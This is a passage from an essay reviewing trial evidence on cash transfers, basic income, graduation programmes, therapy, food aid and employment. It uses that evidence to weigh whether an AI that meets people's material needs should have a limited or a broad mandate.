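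Both results could be true, since four-year-olds are too young to have left school early. The trial could also detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations but could easily miss smaller ones. As of mid-2026, Baby's First Years' *Publications, by date of publication* lists nothing on the children after age four. For now, the best reading is that $333 a month does not noticeably change a young child's development in the US, though it may do some good later.

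### Whole villages in Kenya

In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages, so its trial is closer to a universal income than any of those above. The trial covers 295 villages. According to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, adults in 44 of them receive about $0.75 a day for twelve years, enough for the most basic needs. Adults in another 80 villages received the same daily amount for only two years, those in a third group of villages received a lump sum, and those in the remaining 100 received nothing.

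*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compared the groups when the villages with twelve-year and two-year payments had received the same amount. Villages promised twelve years of payments had more businesses and higher revenues than villages without payments. People did not work less overall, but moved from working for employers to working for themselves. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects, while the lump sums did at least as well as the twelve-year payments.

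Banerjee and colleagues explain this by the cost of starting a business. A woman who wants to open a shop can buy enough stock with a lump sum, but not with $0.75 a day. She can also save up the daily payments, and she can afford to save more of them when she knows that ten more years of payments are coming. The difference between the two-year and twelve-year groups therefore shows that an expected income can change behaviour before people receive it. An AI that guaranteed an income for life might have an even larger effect, if people believed the guarantee.

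*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses. They were still less hungry, sick and depressed than people in other villages, though the differences were modest.

A separate experiment in Kenya measured how cash payments affect recipients' neighbours. GiveDirectly made one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households, and a lottery decided which of 653 villages took part. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) estimated in "General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers" that each dollar added about $2.50 to the local economy. Recipients spent money in local shops, whose owners and workers then spent more, so households that had received nothing also became better off. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, probably because many shops and mills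 had been partly idle and could serve more customers without raising their costs much.

The same $1,000 payments seem to have saved many children's lives. "Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?" (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses data on more than 100,000 births and estimates that deaths before the first birthday fell by 48%. Many more mothers gave birth in hospital, and they worked much less around the time of the birth. The gains were largest for families who received the money close to the birth and lived near a clinic with a doctor. The money saved lives because it gave families access to care that already existed nearby. Infant deaths returned to their earlier level after the programme ended.

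### A permanent payment in Alaska

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. It came to $1,606 per person in 2019, or about $6,400 for a family of four. Researchers can use the dividend to study the effects of a universal payment with no end date, which most trials cannot measure.

"The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers" (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend. The dividend had no effect on the share of people employed, but raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people work less, but the extra spending creates jobs for others. The evidence comes from one unusual state, though, and the dividend, at $1,606 a year, is too small to live on.

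Alaska's experience also shows that even a permanent payment depends on political support. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor used a veto to cut the dividend roughly in half.

### Why results look stronger in poor countries

Cash has had larger effects on hunger, business and survival in Kenya than in the United States. The clearest reason is that some deadly problems in Kenya are cheap to solve. A few dollars for transport and hospital fees may save a baby in rural Kenya. In Dallas, a poor woman can usually give birth in hospital without the extra cash, and health problems such as diabetes or back pain are much harder to fix with $1,000 a month.

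The payments in Kenya were also larger relative to what people had. The one-off $1,000 was worth about three-quarters of a household's yearly spending. Poor Kenyans often cannot borrow, so a person with a good business idea may lack only the money to start. OpenResearch's participants could often borrow, if only at high interest rates, and opening a business that could compete in Chicago takes more than a few months' payments.

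Governments in rich countries already provide part of what a basic income would pay for. In a US trial, food assistance, public health insurance and free schools are available to both the people who receive the cash and the comparison group, so the trial measures only the effect of adding cash to those programs. A trial in a country with no safety net comes closer to measuring the effect of basic provision as a whole.

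The contrast is weaker for how people feel. Bohmann and colleagues cite a review of trials in poor and middle-income countries that found average gains of 0.07 standard deviations in mental health and 0.13 in life satisfaction, well below the German figures. Relieving severe poverty can evidently save lives without making people much happier.

### The argument over the US results

People who have read the same US papers disagree about what they mean, as *Would a universal basic income (UBI) work?* noted soon after the first results appeared. Even the researchers emphasise different things. In Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024), Sarah Miller advised governments that want better health to start with health policies. Elizabeth Rhodes, OpenResearch's research director, stressed that cash let people meet their particular needs.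 Both can be right, because a payment can do little to treat illness and still be useful to the person who receives it.

Part of the disagreement is about work. Critics can point out that recipients earned less and did not retrain or find better jobs, while supporters can reply that working 1.3 fewer hours a week is a small change, and that Vivalt and colleagues estimate only about 4 cents in lost tax revenue for each dollar paid. Before the results came out, the researchers asked other economists to predict them. Economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research were fairly accurate about the fall in work, but they expected bigger improvements in wages and education than the trial found. The results were disappointing because recipients made no investment that would later make up for the lost work.

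Summaries of the trial also differ in tone. In July 2025, OpenResearch announced "clear improvements in parenting quality". In January 2026, Vivalt and colleagues wrote that the same research showed limited effects on parenting and children overall. Parents spent more on their children but also reported that the children had more developmental difficulties and stress, perhaps because the parents were watching them more closely.

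OpenResearch acknowledges in its report, quoted by the news site Futurism, that cash alone cannot solve chronic illness, a lack of childcare or high housing costs. Treatment and housing are material needs, so an AI limited to basic provision would have to supply them, not just send people $1,000 and hope they could find them. The US trial is therefore stronger evidence against a modest payment than against basic provision itself.

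### From a cash trial to an AI provider

None of these programmes gave a whole country a permanent, complete guarantee. The table shows how near each one came.

| Programme | Did it cover basic needs by itself? | How long it lasted | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch | No | 3 years | 1,000 people among millions |
| Finland | Barely | 2 years | 2,000 unemployed people |
| Germany | Nearly, for someone living alone | 3 years | 107 people |
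| Baby's First Years | No | 40 months, later extended to 76 | 400 mothers |
| Kenya, long-term group | Yes, the most basic ones | 12 years | Every adult in 44 villages |
| Alaska | No | No end date | Nearly every resident |

Short trials probably understate how much people would cut back on work if their income were guaranteed for life. Someone who quits for three years has to explain the gap to the next employer, and the OpenResearch recipients stepped up their job search as the payments neared their end. Alaska's permanent dividend did not reduce employment, but it is too small to show whether a larger payment would.

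The size of the payment also matters. Suppose an AI guaranteed each household $40,000 a year. At the OpenResearch rate of 28 cents less earned for each dollar received, a household would earn $11,200 less, which is 23% of the control group's average of about $48,200. This extrapolation is crude, and the true figure could be much higher. Vivalt and colleagues found signs that better-off participants cut their earnings more, and concluded that as people's incomes rise, they value free time more relative to what they could buy by working.

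The effects might also differ if everyone received the money at once. A German who went part-time still had friends and family who worked ordinary hours. If they had all gone part-time too, he might have had more company, or the habit of working might have weakened for everyone. Only the Kenyan villages and Alaska offer much evidence on this. The low inflation in Kenya is reassuring, but shops there could buy more stock from other regions, and the money came from foreign donors, which a country funding its own payments would not have.

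Recipients in these trials could have complained to a newspaper, a court or their member of parliament if the payers had treated them badly, and most had other sources of income. No trial has tested how people feel or behave when they depend on a single, far more capable provider for their food. The German recipients gained autonomy because they had more choices, and they might not have gained it if they had depended on such a provider.

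Perhaps the largest difference is that people in every trial could still find paid work or start a business. Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work helped recipients in the German trial, because a job provides company, status and daily structure as well as a wage. An AI that did most jobs would remove that benefit. In Kenya, much of the gain came from people opening small businesses and selling to their neighbours. An AI that gave away goods could take their customers, as imports of used clothing seem to have done to African tailors.

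The findings on survival and hunger should apply best to an income provided by AI, because they depend least on who pays or on whether there are jobs. A baby can be born safely in a Kenyan hospital whether or not there is a labour market, and an AI could build the hospital too. The German gains in wellbeing are a less certain guide, because they came from 107 people who had jobs, good public services and control of their own money. An AI could easily make the same payments, but it would also have to avoid destroying the jobs and friendships that seem to have made the money so valuable.

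## Does adding other help to money work better than money alone?

The cash trials gave people money and left the rest to them, much as an AI with a limited mandate would. Other programmes give money and also coach people, treat their depression or change how their village makes decisions. Trials that compare the two kinds of programme are the closest human evidence on whether a limited or a broad mandate works better. The comparison is only a rough one, because much of the extra help has a material purpose, such as teaching a woman to keep her goats alive so that she earns more.

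### Goats and a weekly visitor

The best-known combined programme, from the large Bangladeshi development organisation BRAC, is called graduation because it aims to help very poor households graduate from needing aid. *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) tested versions of it on 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. In most places, villagers ranked their neighbours by wealth, staff checked those ranked poorest, and a lottery decided which of them could join.

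Each household that joined chose an asset from a list, usually livestock, worth $437 to $1,228 after adjusting for local prices. The household also received training and, in most countries, several months of food or cash, help with saving and some health education. A field worker visited, usually every week, for up to two years to give advice and encouragement.

After about two years, people in these households consumed $4.55 a month more than the control group's average of $78.80. The gain was about the same a year after the visits stopped. Gains in food security and assets also lasted, but the improvement in mental health shrank from 0.10 to 0.07 standard deviations over that year, and women lost the extra say in household decisions they had gained during the programme.

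Assuming the gains last for ever, the benefits exceeded the costs in every country except Honduras, where most households chose chickens and many of the birds died of disease. In India, the gains could shrink by 31% a year and still cover the costs, but in Ghana, a decline of more than 1.8% a year would leave the benefits below the costs.

Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021), in *Long-Term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, followed some of India's poorest households for ten years. The gains grew for the first seven years and persisted until the tenth, with effects of 0.6 standard deviations on consumption and 0.3 on income. One main reason was that households in the programme were better able to move into better-paid jobs, often by migrating. They would not have that way out of poverty if an AI did most of the work.

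The six-country trial could not show which parts of the programme mattered, but extra groups in Ghana gave some indication. *Unpacking a Multi-Faceted Program to Build Sustainable Income for the Very Poor* (Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues, 2022) found that productive assets alone did not match the full programme's gains, and that savings accounts with a deposit collector produced only short-lived gains. According to an earlier draft of the Ghana study, the assets were four goats per household. Those households later had more goats than the control group but fewer than households in the full programme, and they were more likely to have got rid of other animals.

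This is evidence against a provider that gives people goods and no other help. It is weaker evidence against one that gives money, because families in the goats-only group got goats even if they needed something else, such as a new roof, which money could have helped pay for.

Coaching is also expensive. In the six-country trial, training and visits cost on average about twice as much as the goods and cash, so households might have done better with the money instead. *Cash-plus* (Sedlmayr, Shah and Sulaiman, 2020) tested this in Uganda. One group received cash, training and mentoring, while another received the whole budget as cash, which more than doubled the grant. The study, which covered 5,264 people at its final survey, found that simpler versions of the programme tended to work less well.

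In a trial in Rwanda, however, cash helped more than training. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022) compared a US-funded job-skills course for underemployed young people with cash of the same value. Both increased working hours and savings, but the cash also raised income and consumption. The course was better only at teaching people about business. Some training is therefore not worth more than its cost in cash, though good coaching evidently can be.

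An AI could coach everyone for almost nothing, so it would not have to reduce payments to fund the coaching. If it guaranteed food for life, nobody would need to become self-supporting. Coaching might still be worth offering so that people could manage if the AI failed or they wanted to live without it.

### Training and a village film in Niger

A trial in Niger is closer to the choice facing an AI that already meets basic needs, because everyone in the trial was already receiving monthly government cash. *Tackling psychosocial and capital constraints to alleviate poverty* (Bossuroy, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) covered 4,712 very poor households in 322 villages. The control villages received only the cash, while all the others also received a core programme of savings groups, coaching and business training for women.

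On top of the core programme, some villages got a one-off cash grant for each woman, some got psychosocial help and some got both. The psychosocial help was life-skills training and a film shown to the whole village, followed by a discussion of people's hopes and local social norms. The table gives the effects relative to the control villages, in standard deviations, about 18 months after the programme.

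| What women received besides the core programme | Cost per woman, including the core | Consumption | Mental health | Control over own earnings | Closeness to community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | $482 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Psychosocial help | $263 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Both | $584 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Women who received both the grant and psychosocial help had consumption 0.13 standard deviations higher, and mental health 0.10 higher, than women who received only the grant. Adding the psychosocial help cost about $102 a woman. Adding the grant to psychosocial help cost $321 a woman and raised consumption by 0.07, which could be due to chance. The grant worked faster, though. A year earlier, it had added 0.14 to consumption, while psychosocial help had added 0.09.

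The grant gave women more control over their own earnings, while psychosocial help without the grant brought them closer to their partners and neighbours. Neither gave them a clearly greater say in how the household used its resources. Bossuroy and colleagues suggest this was because women still earned well under half of household income.

The result supports doing more than giving people money, even if the only aim is to reduce poverty. But no group received the core programme alone, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the coaching and savings groups. The government's monthly cash also fell far short of a full guarantee. A film that encourages women to start businesses is less useful to them once they have plenty to eat.

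### Cash against therapy

In rural Kenya, money did more for people's state of mind than therapy did. *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program* (Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro, 2020) reports a trial of the two with 5,756 participants. J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Cash Transfers and Psychotherapy on Well-being in Kenya*, lists 540 households in the cash group, 525 in the therapy group, 493 in a group offered both, and 1,703 in a comparison group that got neither. The cash grant was $485, as much as one person typically spent in 20 months. The therapy, which the World Health Organization had designed for poor countries, was five 90-minute sessions with a trained community health worker.

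A year later, the cash group was consuming 20% more than the comparison group and scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on an index of psychological wellbeing. Therapy alone had no measurable effect on consumption or wellbeing, even among people who had been in distress at the start. The group offered both cash and therapy scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on the wellbeing index, about the same as with cash alone, but their life satisfaction rose more (0.39 against 0.21).

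The same therapy had worked in Kenya before. Bryant and colleagues (2017) gave it to distressed women in Nairobi who had experienced gender-based violence. After three months, these women were clearly less distressed than women who received ordinary care. J-PAL reports that the researchers think the therapy may work best on a specific problem rather than on general distress.

Trials elsewhere fit that explanation. Bhat and colleagues (2022) traced 775 people in India who were depressed when they joined one of two trials of brief therapy. Four to five years later, those who had received therapy were 11 percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. They were no more likely to have a job and did not consume more, so the therapy reduced depression but not poverty.

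In Liberia, Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan (2017) recruited 999 men who were involved in crime or at high risk of it, and offered each of them eight weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, $200, both or neither. Therapy alone and cash alone each reduced crime at first, but the effects faded within a year. Ten years later, men who had received both were still about half as likely as the control group to be involved in crimes such as robbery and drug selling.

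These trials support offering therapy to people with a particular problem, rather than sending a counsellor to everyone, so an AI that searched the whole population for signs of unhappiness might achieve little for most people. The Kenyan result also comes from people who were short of money. In the US trial by OpenResearch, $1,000 a month did not produce a lasting improvement in mental health. If an AI had already ended poverty, the remaining unhappiness would be the kind that money does not cure, and therapy might compare better with money.

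### Food or the money to buy it

A provider of basic goods also has to decide whether to deliver the goods or give people money to buy them. In southern Mexico, the government trucked boxes of food to some villages, gave others cash of equal value and left the rest as a control group. The experiment covered 208 villages, according to J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico*. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) found that the boxes lowered local food prices by about 4%, while cash raised them very slightly. Both kinds of aid gave families more to spend on food, but only the boxes increased the supply of it.

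A 2011 version of the Mexican study estimated that the lower prices were worth 11% as much to consumers as the transfer itself. Local producers bore the cost, because they had to sell for less. The effects were larger in poorer, more isolated villages, where few traders competed. An AI that gave cash to people in such villages might also need to make sure that food arrived.

*Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2012) found that the food boxes in the Mexican trial did not raise total food consumption more than cash did, since most families would have bought at least that much food anyway. The boxes changed which foods people ate, but this made no meaningful difference to health. Governments often give food instead of cash because they fear that people will waste the money, and Cunha found little in the trial to justify this.

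*Cash, food, or vouchers?* (Hidrobo, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar test in northern Ecuador, where households received $40 a month for six months as cash, supermarket vouchers or food. All three improved people's diets. According to a summary of the results, food raised calories the most, vouchers increased variety the most, and food was the least cost-effective. Delivering each food ration cost about $11, compared with about $3 for cash or vouchers. Lhachimi and Seuring (2019) reproduced these results and found them robust.

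An AI with driverless lorries could deliver food far more cheaply, which would weaken the financial case for cash. It would still have to decide whether to aim for calories, variety or what the family preferred. Hidrobo, Peterman and Heise (2016) found that the Ecuadorian payments also reduced physical or sexual violence by partners by 6 to 7 percentage points, whichever form they took and without any counselling. An AI limited to providing food and money can therefore bring some of the benefits that people might want from a broader mandate.

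### The words that come with the money

Cash gives people more choice than food, but it can be more embarrassing to accept. *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, by Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki, found that people attach shame to taking money from a charity, and suggests looking for ways to remove that shame.

A giver could also add a message about what the money is for. Thomas, Otis and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity*, gave small payments to 565 people in poor districts of Nairobi, each with one of three messages chosen at random. One described the payment as poverty relief, another said it would help people pursue their own goals, and the third said it would help them support their families and communities. Recipients then chose whether to watch videos that taught business skills or videos for entertainment.

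Both hopeful messages made people more confident that they could succeed. Only the message about community clearly led more of them to choose the business videos, and it also reduced the stigma they felt. In a Stanford University summary, Hazel Markus, one of the researchers, recommended "messages that affirm dignity and agency rather than need or vulnerability".

The experiment measured a choice made minutes after a small payment, so it cannot show whether anyone's life changed, but it does show that a provider affects people's choices even when it attaches no conditions to the money. Every payment needs some explanation, and even the label "poverty relief" on a bank transfer sends a message. A superintelligence could work out which words would most influence each recipient. Requiring the same plain, published message for everyone would limit that power, but it would also rule out a kinder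 message for someone who needed one.

### Better wells, much the same village politics

Helping people govern themselves would be a more ambitious addition to a mandate. After Sierra Leone's civil war, a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) tried this in villages, giving each one a grant of about $100 per household for local projects. Facilitators also spent months helping villagers set up committees and plan the spending, with rules to ensure that women and young people took part. Development agencies call this approach community-driven development.

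A lottery decided which villages took part. IPA's *Community Driven Development in Sierra Leone* describes the study, which covered 2,832 households in 236 villages between 2005 and 2009. The researchers both asked how villages behaved and observed it directly. For example, they offered each village a choice between salt and batteries and watched who took part in the decision. They also gave villagers vouchers for building materials that could be used only if the villagers raised some money themselves.

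*Reshaping Institutions* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2011) found that villages in the programme had better public facilities. But they were no better at raising money, and women and other marginalised people had no more influence over decisions. IGC's *Community-driven development in post-conflict Sierra Leone* also reports that households became better off, while trust and the number of local groups did not clearly change.

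When the researchers returned eleven years after the programme began, the gains in public facilities and local trade had lasted, and local institutions had now improved modestly (*Long Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021). The early results may therefore have been too pessimistic, but public facilities still improved much more than local institutions did.

That is perhaps to be expected, since a village can build a well in a few weeks, but its chief may have inherited his authority from people who ruled for generations. Requiring women to attend a meeting does not make anyone listen to them. An AI could organise better meetings, but it could not give a village the experience of fighting for and winning its own reforms. If the AI imposed the reforms, it would take over the chief's role without making the village more democratic.

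### The argument against planners

In *The White Man's Burden* (2006), the economist William Easterly offers a general explanation for failures of outside help. He contrasts planners, who decide from above what poor people need, with searchers, who try things and keep what people want. A shopkeeper is a searcher, because unsold stock quickly reveals a mistake. Poor people cannot vote an aid agency out or take their business elsewhere, so its mistakes can continue for years.

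Easterly's argument draws on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society". Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and no central office could gather it all before it went out of date. Prices let people act on it without anyone knowing all of it.

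Angus Deaton, another economist, argues in *The Great Escape* (2013) that giving more aid does not automatically produce more development, because aid can weaken the institutions a country needs in order to develop. A government that lives on aid depends less on its citizens' consent than one that has to raise taxes and give them something in return. Deaton also warns against relying too much on trials, which may show that something worked in one place without showing why, or whether it would work elsewhere.

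Defenders of aid reply that planning works well when needs vary little. A planned worldwide campaign eradicated smallpox, and its planners could safely assume that villagers wanted to avoid the disease. Easterly used mosquito nets as an example of waste, citing a Zambian programme in which 70% of people who got free nets did not use them. But Cohen and Dupas (2010) compared free and subsidised nets at Kenyan clinics for pregnant women, and found that women who got free nets were just as likely to use them as women who paid. Charging 60 cents cut the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points.

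The graduation programme also worked in several very different countries, though staff studied local markets and let people choose their own assets. On the whole, the evidence suggests that outsiders can supply vaccines, nets and livestock quite reliably but have more trouble changing how a village makes decisions.

### Would a superintelligence know enough?

A superintelligence would overcome much of Hayek's objection, because it could talk to every household every day and notice the half-empty ship before it sailed. It could have vaccinated the Honduran chickens. It could also have worked out which Kenyans would benefit from therapy, but only by watching their private lives closely.

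Some knowledge does not exist until people act. When the Indian families chose their animals, they probably did not know that some families would later prosper by taking jobs elsewhere. An AI might have predicted this, but people also change their minds about what they want as they go along. An AI that supplied whatever it expected a family to want in ten years might keep the family from ever wanting anything else.

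Local people are not always right either. In Sierra Leone, local policymakers were too optimistic about the village programme, though in the Nairobi study recipients predicted which message would work best more accurately than small pilot experiments did. An AI might well predict better than both the policymakers and the recipients. That would weaken the most common argument for cash, that poor people know best what they need.

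The remaining argument for cash is that the money and the life belong to the recipient. Even if an AI correctly predicts that a young man will regret spending his grant on a motorbike, he still has a reason to want to make the decision himself. The German income trial suggests that control over money may be part of why cash improves wellbeing.

Knowing more also doesn't resolve Easterly's concern about accountability or Deaton's about consent. An aid agency that knew everything could still ignore complaints, and a government funded by an AI would depend on its taxpayers even less than one funded by donors. People would still need a way to reject the help and make the provider change it.

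### Could people refuse?

The additions differed as much in how easily people could refuse them as in how well they worked.

| Addition | Did it help? | Could recipients refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching and training with livestock, six countries | Yes, with weaker results in Honduras and Peru | They could decline the whole programme |
| Life-skills training and village film, Niger | Yes, at low cost | The monthly cash did not depend on it, but the film was meant to change the whole village |
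| General therapy, Kenya | No measurable effect | Yes |
| Therapy for a specific problem, Kenya, India and Liberia | Yes, and it lasted longer in Liberia when combined with cash | Yes |
| Food instead of cash, Mexico and Ecuador | More calories in Ecuador and lower prices in Mexico | They could not ask for cash instead |
| A hopeful message, Kenya | Yes, in the short term | No, because it came with the money |
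| Organising village government, Sierra Leone | Little at first, modestly after eleven years | Individuals could stay away from meetings but not from the results |

West Bengal was the only site in the graduation trial with many refusals. There, 35% of the households that won the lottery turned the programme down. According to Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, some villagers wrongly believed that the organisation wanted to convert them to Christianity and that accepting an animal meant taking part in Christian rituals. Some wives feared that their husbands would mishandle the animal and embarrass them in front of the village. These wives may have been right, since they probably knew their husbands better than the organisation did.

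Everyone selected at the other five sites joined, but that doesn't prove they wanted every part of the programme. A very poor family can hardly turn down a package that includes food, so its agreement to join is weaker evidence that it wanted the coaching or the saving. Some households in Peru received their monthly cash only if their children went to school and had health check-ups. In Ethiopia, households had to save the full value of their animals before they could withdraw any of the money. Only 15 of 458 failed to do so, even though they would have kept the animals if they had missed the deposits.

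An AI could avoid this problem by supplying food unconditionally and offering everything else separately. Niger's government handled its monthly cash this way, so a woman could skip the life-skills course and still be paid. It was harder for her to avoid neighbours who had seen the film and changed their minds about what women should do.

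## Do people find meaning once their needs are met?

Limiting AI to meeting material needs assumes that people who are guaranteed food, housing and medical care will find company, status and purpose for themselves. Many adults now get some of these from a job, and an AI that did most of the work would take away the job while supplying the goods. The most useful test would therefore compare people who are given money with people who earn the same amount by working.

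### Work and cash in a refugee camp

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had fled attacks by Myanmar's army. The refugees lived mainly on rations, could not legally take a formal job, and spent about eight hours of the waking day on things like napping or sitting idle.

The researchers randomly assigned 149 camp blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks. People in the work group had a part-time job walking around their block four times a day and marking on a picture sheet what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average, and paid 450 taka ($5.30) a week. The cash group received the same 450 taka for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and the control group received 50 taka for the survey. The 450 taka was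 enough to at least double what a refugee could consume.

The main outcome was an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and sense of control. Work raised the index by 0.21 compared with the control group, while cash raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Both groups became more satisfied with their lives, but work improved almost everything else in the index more than cash did. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which people can't easily fake to please an interviewer.

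After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work and asked what wage they would accept. About two-thirds would work for nothing (the paper's figures range from 66% to 70%). More than half would work unpaid even if they could instead earn 200 taka, more than a day's wage, by answering a short survey.

Relief from boredom doesn't seem to explain this, since people who had been more idle before the experiment gained no more than the others, and a printed calendar of work days made no difference. The clearest change was in how much people thought they mattered to their families. Men rated their standing in the family higher when they worked and, if anything, lower when they only received cash. Women rated theirs higher in both groups, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps* reports that they benefited nearly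 as much from cash alone as from work.

Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The job was light, the employer was kind, and the refugees had hardly any other way to be useful. *Workfare, Wellbeing and Consumption* (Bhanot, Han and Jang, 2018) describes an earlier ten-day experiment with 432 poor residents of Nairobi. It also found that people felt better working than waiting for their payments, but waiting is an especially dull alternative. Someone with a secure income, a garden and freedom to travel would have more to do than either group.

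Still, the result in the camp is a problem for the assumption behind a limited mandate. The people who received cash had as much free time as before and more money, yet most of the index had barely changed after two months. They didn't organise anything like the work themselves, though it was simple enough that they could have.

### Marienthal, then and now

Social scientists have long suspected that a job provides more than pay. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed in the Great Depression. Many villagers did little with their free time, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Loans from the village library fell by about half, although borrowing had become free. The researchers also timed people walking down the main street. The men had slowed down and often stopped, while the women,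 who still had households to run, walked faster.

Jahoda later argued that a job meets five needs besides income. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them active. Employers don't set out to provide these, but they come with the work. On this account, an unemployed person with plenty of money would have to arrange all five themselves.

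The Marienthal study couldn't show whether that was true. The people in it had lost their wages as well as their jobs, and many were short of food, so poverty alone might have made them listless.

Ninety years later, the public employment service guaranteed a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. The guarantee ran from October 2020 to March 2024. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. Some participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents or worked on projects they had proposed themselves, such as a bike trail. Nobody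 who was offered a job turned it down, even though there was no penalty for refusing.

In February 2021, Kasy and Lehner compared the people already at work with those still waiting to start. The table shows how much better the first group scored on Jahoda's five benefits and on money worries, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benefit of a job | Gain | Probability of a gain this large by chance |
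|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.11 | 6% |
| Social contact | 0.09 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.06 | 16% |
| Structure to the day | 0.05 | 17% |

The evidence is good for recognition, fair for activity and weak for the other three, partly because only 43 people answered these questions. Anxiety and depression did not clearly improve. The participants' incomes rose by about €390 a month, to €1,280, so this trial, unlike the Rohingya study, can't separate the effect of the work from the effect of the money. A year later, participants still scored well above unemployed people in similar towns, although only about 30% of those contacted in the towns responded.

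Both researchers also helped to evaluate one of the basic income trials, or worked alongside those who did, and they don't treat the two policies as rivals. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by Kasy and Lehner for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, argues that cash gives people autonomy and safety but does not by itself bring meaning, status or a structured day. Kasy and Lehner think this matters most for the long-term unemployed. The German recipients, who mostly had jobs, gained a stronger sense of purpose from cash alone. An AI that met people's material needs might therefore do little harm to those who already have full lives, but a good deal of harm to those who depend on a job for company and respect.

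### People who do well without a job

Millions of people already live without paid work, and many of them are content. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 203,000 people in 22 countries and averaged their answers to twelve questions about health, happiness, meaning, character, relationships and money. On a scale of 0 to 10, retired people scored 7.32, employees 7.20, homemakers 7.05 and people looking for work 6.51. The gap between employed and unemployed people was 1.50 points in the United States but only 0.09 in Kenya.

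These are averages for people who differ in many other ways. Retired people are older, for example, and unhappiness can lead to losing a job. But the pattern suggests that the harm of not having a job depends partly on what other people expect. People expect a 45-year-old American to work, but they don't expect it of a 75-year-old woman.

German data support this explanation. In "Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment" (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb followed unemployed people who went straight into retirement. They had no job before or after, yet they became substantially more satisfied with their lives. The researchers argue that retirement freed them from the social rule that people of working age should have a job. If an AI made paid work unusual, that rule might weaken for everyone, and being without a job would no longer suggest that a person had failed.

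Retirement can also increase people's sense of purpose. In "The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life", Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) used the ages at which Americans qualify for a state pension to separate the effect of retiring from people's reasons for retiring. They found that purpose rose after retirement, mainly among poorer people who had disliked their jobs. The five benefits of work that Jahoda described may therefore come more from good jobs than from bad ones.

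Lottery winners are useful to study because chance decides who wins and they are younger than most retired people. Gardner and Oswald (2007), in "Money and Mental Wellbeing", found that Britons who won between £1,000 and £120,000 had better mental health two years later than people who won little or nothing. But most winners don't stop working. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001) surveyed lottery players in Massachusetts and found that a prize of about $15,000 a year for twenty years hardly changed how much people worked, while $80,000 a year reduced it considerably. Winners of the smaller prize, which is closer to basic provision, kept their jobs and had the money as well. People would lose that choice if an AI did the jobs.

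Evidence from people who choose to work part-time suggests that a little work may be enough. In the Netherlands, where most working women with partners have part-time jobs, Booth and van Ours (2013) found that these women were very satisfied with their jobs and had little wish to change their hours. "A Shorter Working Week for Everyone" (Kamerāde et al., 2019) found that about one day of paid work a week gave British workers most of the mental health benefit of having a job. That fits the Rohingya result, which came from seven and a half hours of work a week. If this holds generally, a society could share out a small amount of remaining work and keep much of what a job provides.

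But all these groups live among people who work. A retired nurse has colleagues to remember, a pension she feels she earned, and grandchildren who need a babysitter while their parents are at the office. A twenty-year-old whom no one had ever needed would start with much less, and no study covers a whole generation of such people.

### Richer countries and meaning

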